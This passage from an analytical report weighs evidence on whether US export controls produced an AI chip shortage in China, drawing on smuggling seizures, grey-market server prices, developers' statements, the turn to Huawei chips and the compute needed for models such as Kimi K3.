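Seizures give a minimum only for attempted smuggling, because the seized chips never arrived. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs officers stopped 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October. Together the two shipments equal less than 1% of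 the gap in the Malaysian trade data. Allegations of diversion can be too high or too low, so Epoch treats its list as neither a minimum nor a maximum.

When earlier procurement records became public, an Nvidia spokesperson said the purchases were tiny compared with the 100,000 or more chips that advanced AI systems usually need, according to Tom's Hardware. That comparison is fair for training a leading model, but a university laboratory can do useful military research with eight GPUs. WireScreen's *GPU Procurement Report*, which traced 374 companies selling to the Chinese military and related institutions, concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped access.

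Procurement records also show prices that buyers agreed to pay, which dealers' quotes do not. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on a US blacklist since 2001, bought H200s from a local supplier, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Reuters found that it paid 874,700 yuan for two, or about $65,000 each at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That is 17% more than the per-GPU value of an H200 server in April, and more than twice the $25,000 assumed earlier for Nvidia's own sales. A buyer of only two chips probably paid a high mark-up, but the purchase supports the view that Chinese buyers paid well above foreign prices, though far less than six times as much.

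### What developers said and did

DeepSeek has been the most open about a shortage. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes its chief executive as saying in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek repeated the complaint in a technical paper in December 2025, McGuire notes. By January 2026 other Chinese technology leaders were also lowering expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

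The 2024 remark is consistent with that year's cheap A100 rentals, because small, scattered centres were of little use to a developer of DeepSeek's size. Developers' statements are still fairly weak evidence, since a developer whose models lag behind can conveniently blame a chip shortage.

Higher prices and rationing are ambiguous too. Large Chinese clouds raised prices and kept some customers waiting, but providers abroad also raised prices and sold out, so a worldwide shortage could have produced the same behaviour without any export controls. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports more specific evidence from a Caijing analysis, which found that restricted access to high-end GPUs had become the most important cost burden for Chinese data centres.

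The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. This delay is harder to explain by worldwide demand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

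Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence of their access to chips than their statements. They would hardly have ordered $35 billion of RTX Pro 5500 cards if B300s had been freely available. Some institutions were also still buying the A100 more than five years after its release.

The reported shift of 2027 budgets towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers could be large. Analysts now expect domestic chips to take 90% of the Chinese market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so large buyers will soon compete for scarce Chinese chips too.

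The prices help explain the switch. At 250,000 yuan a card, DeepSeek's 950DTs would cost 40 billion yuan and provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents on paper. The same money would buy roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents in B300 servers at October's Shenzhen price, but over 200,000 at the American price. A company that could buy freely would probably choose Nvidia, but one that has to pay grey-market prices has good reason to choose Huawei.

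But Chinese officials had also told companies to prefer domestic chips for running models, and Hart reports that some buyers avoid American chips even when a licence is available. The budgets therefore do not show how much of the switch the US controls caused.

### How scarce chips can produce good models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web. That result seems hard to explain if Chinese developers were very short of chips.

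A single training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the run takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. About 2,900 H100s, or 0.1% of ChinaTalk's total, could finish it in three months at 40% of their peak speed. Shortages hurt more in other work, such as trying many designs before the final run and serving a popular model to millions of people.

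Models that use few of their parameters for each token, such as R1, also need much less arithmetic to train. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that compute-efficient Chinese models are spreading and that Chinese chips are starting to train models as well as run them. The food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

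Another way to save is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer of the stronger model has already paid for the experiments that led to those answers. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000, far less than the computing needed to develop the same skills independently. Distillation is more useful for catching up with the leading models than for passing them, so it better explains a Chinese model that is slightly behind than one that is clearly ahead. It is not publicly known how much Kimi K3 relied on distillation.

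Moonshot may also have had better chips than the controls were meant to allow. A White House official accused it of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same kind of chips remotely in Thailand. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the filings. If the accusations are true, Kimi K3 is better evidence that Chinese developers can get around the controls than that they can succeed without Nvidia.

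A few strong models are therefore consistent with a shortage. Chinese developers' largest data centres remain far smaller than the largest in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

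### Where counts and prices agree and conflict

Chip counts and prices agree best for 2025. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China that year. Around half were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation, enough for some 17,500 eight-GPU servers. Late that year, a B300 server cost only about 10% more in China than in the United States, as one would expect if smuggling was cheap and reliable.

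In 2026 the Supermicro prosecution and other cases disrupted several large operations, and server prices more than quadrupled by October. Epoch had suggested in April that these disruptions might reduce the flow of chips. Its estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show whether prices rose because fewer chips arrived or because buyers wanted more.

Rents and server prices conflict because they imply very different responses to price. If China would have had 20% to 25% of the world's computing power without export controls, it was missing roughly 30% to 45% of that amount, even counting rentals abroad. With a shortage that large, rents would be only about 20% higher than abroad if Chinese customers cut their use by 2% to 3% for every 1% rise in price. Counting only computing power inside China, the shortage would be 50% to 60%, and a sixfold server price implies that customers cut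 their use by only about 0.4% to 0.5% for every 1% rise.

The two figures cannot describe the same customers. Renters have substitutes that the buyers in Shenzhen lack, so it is more natural to compare rents with a count of China's total computing power.
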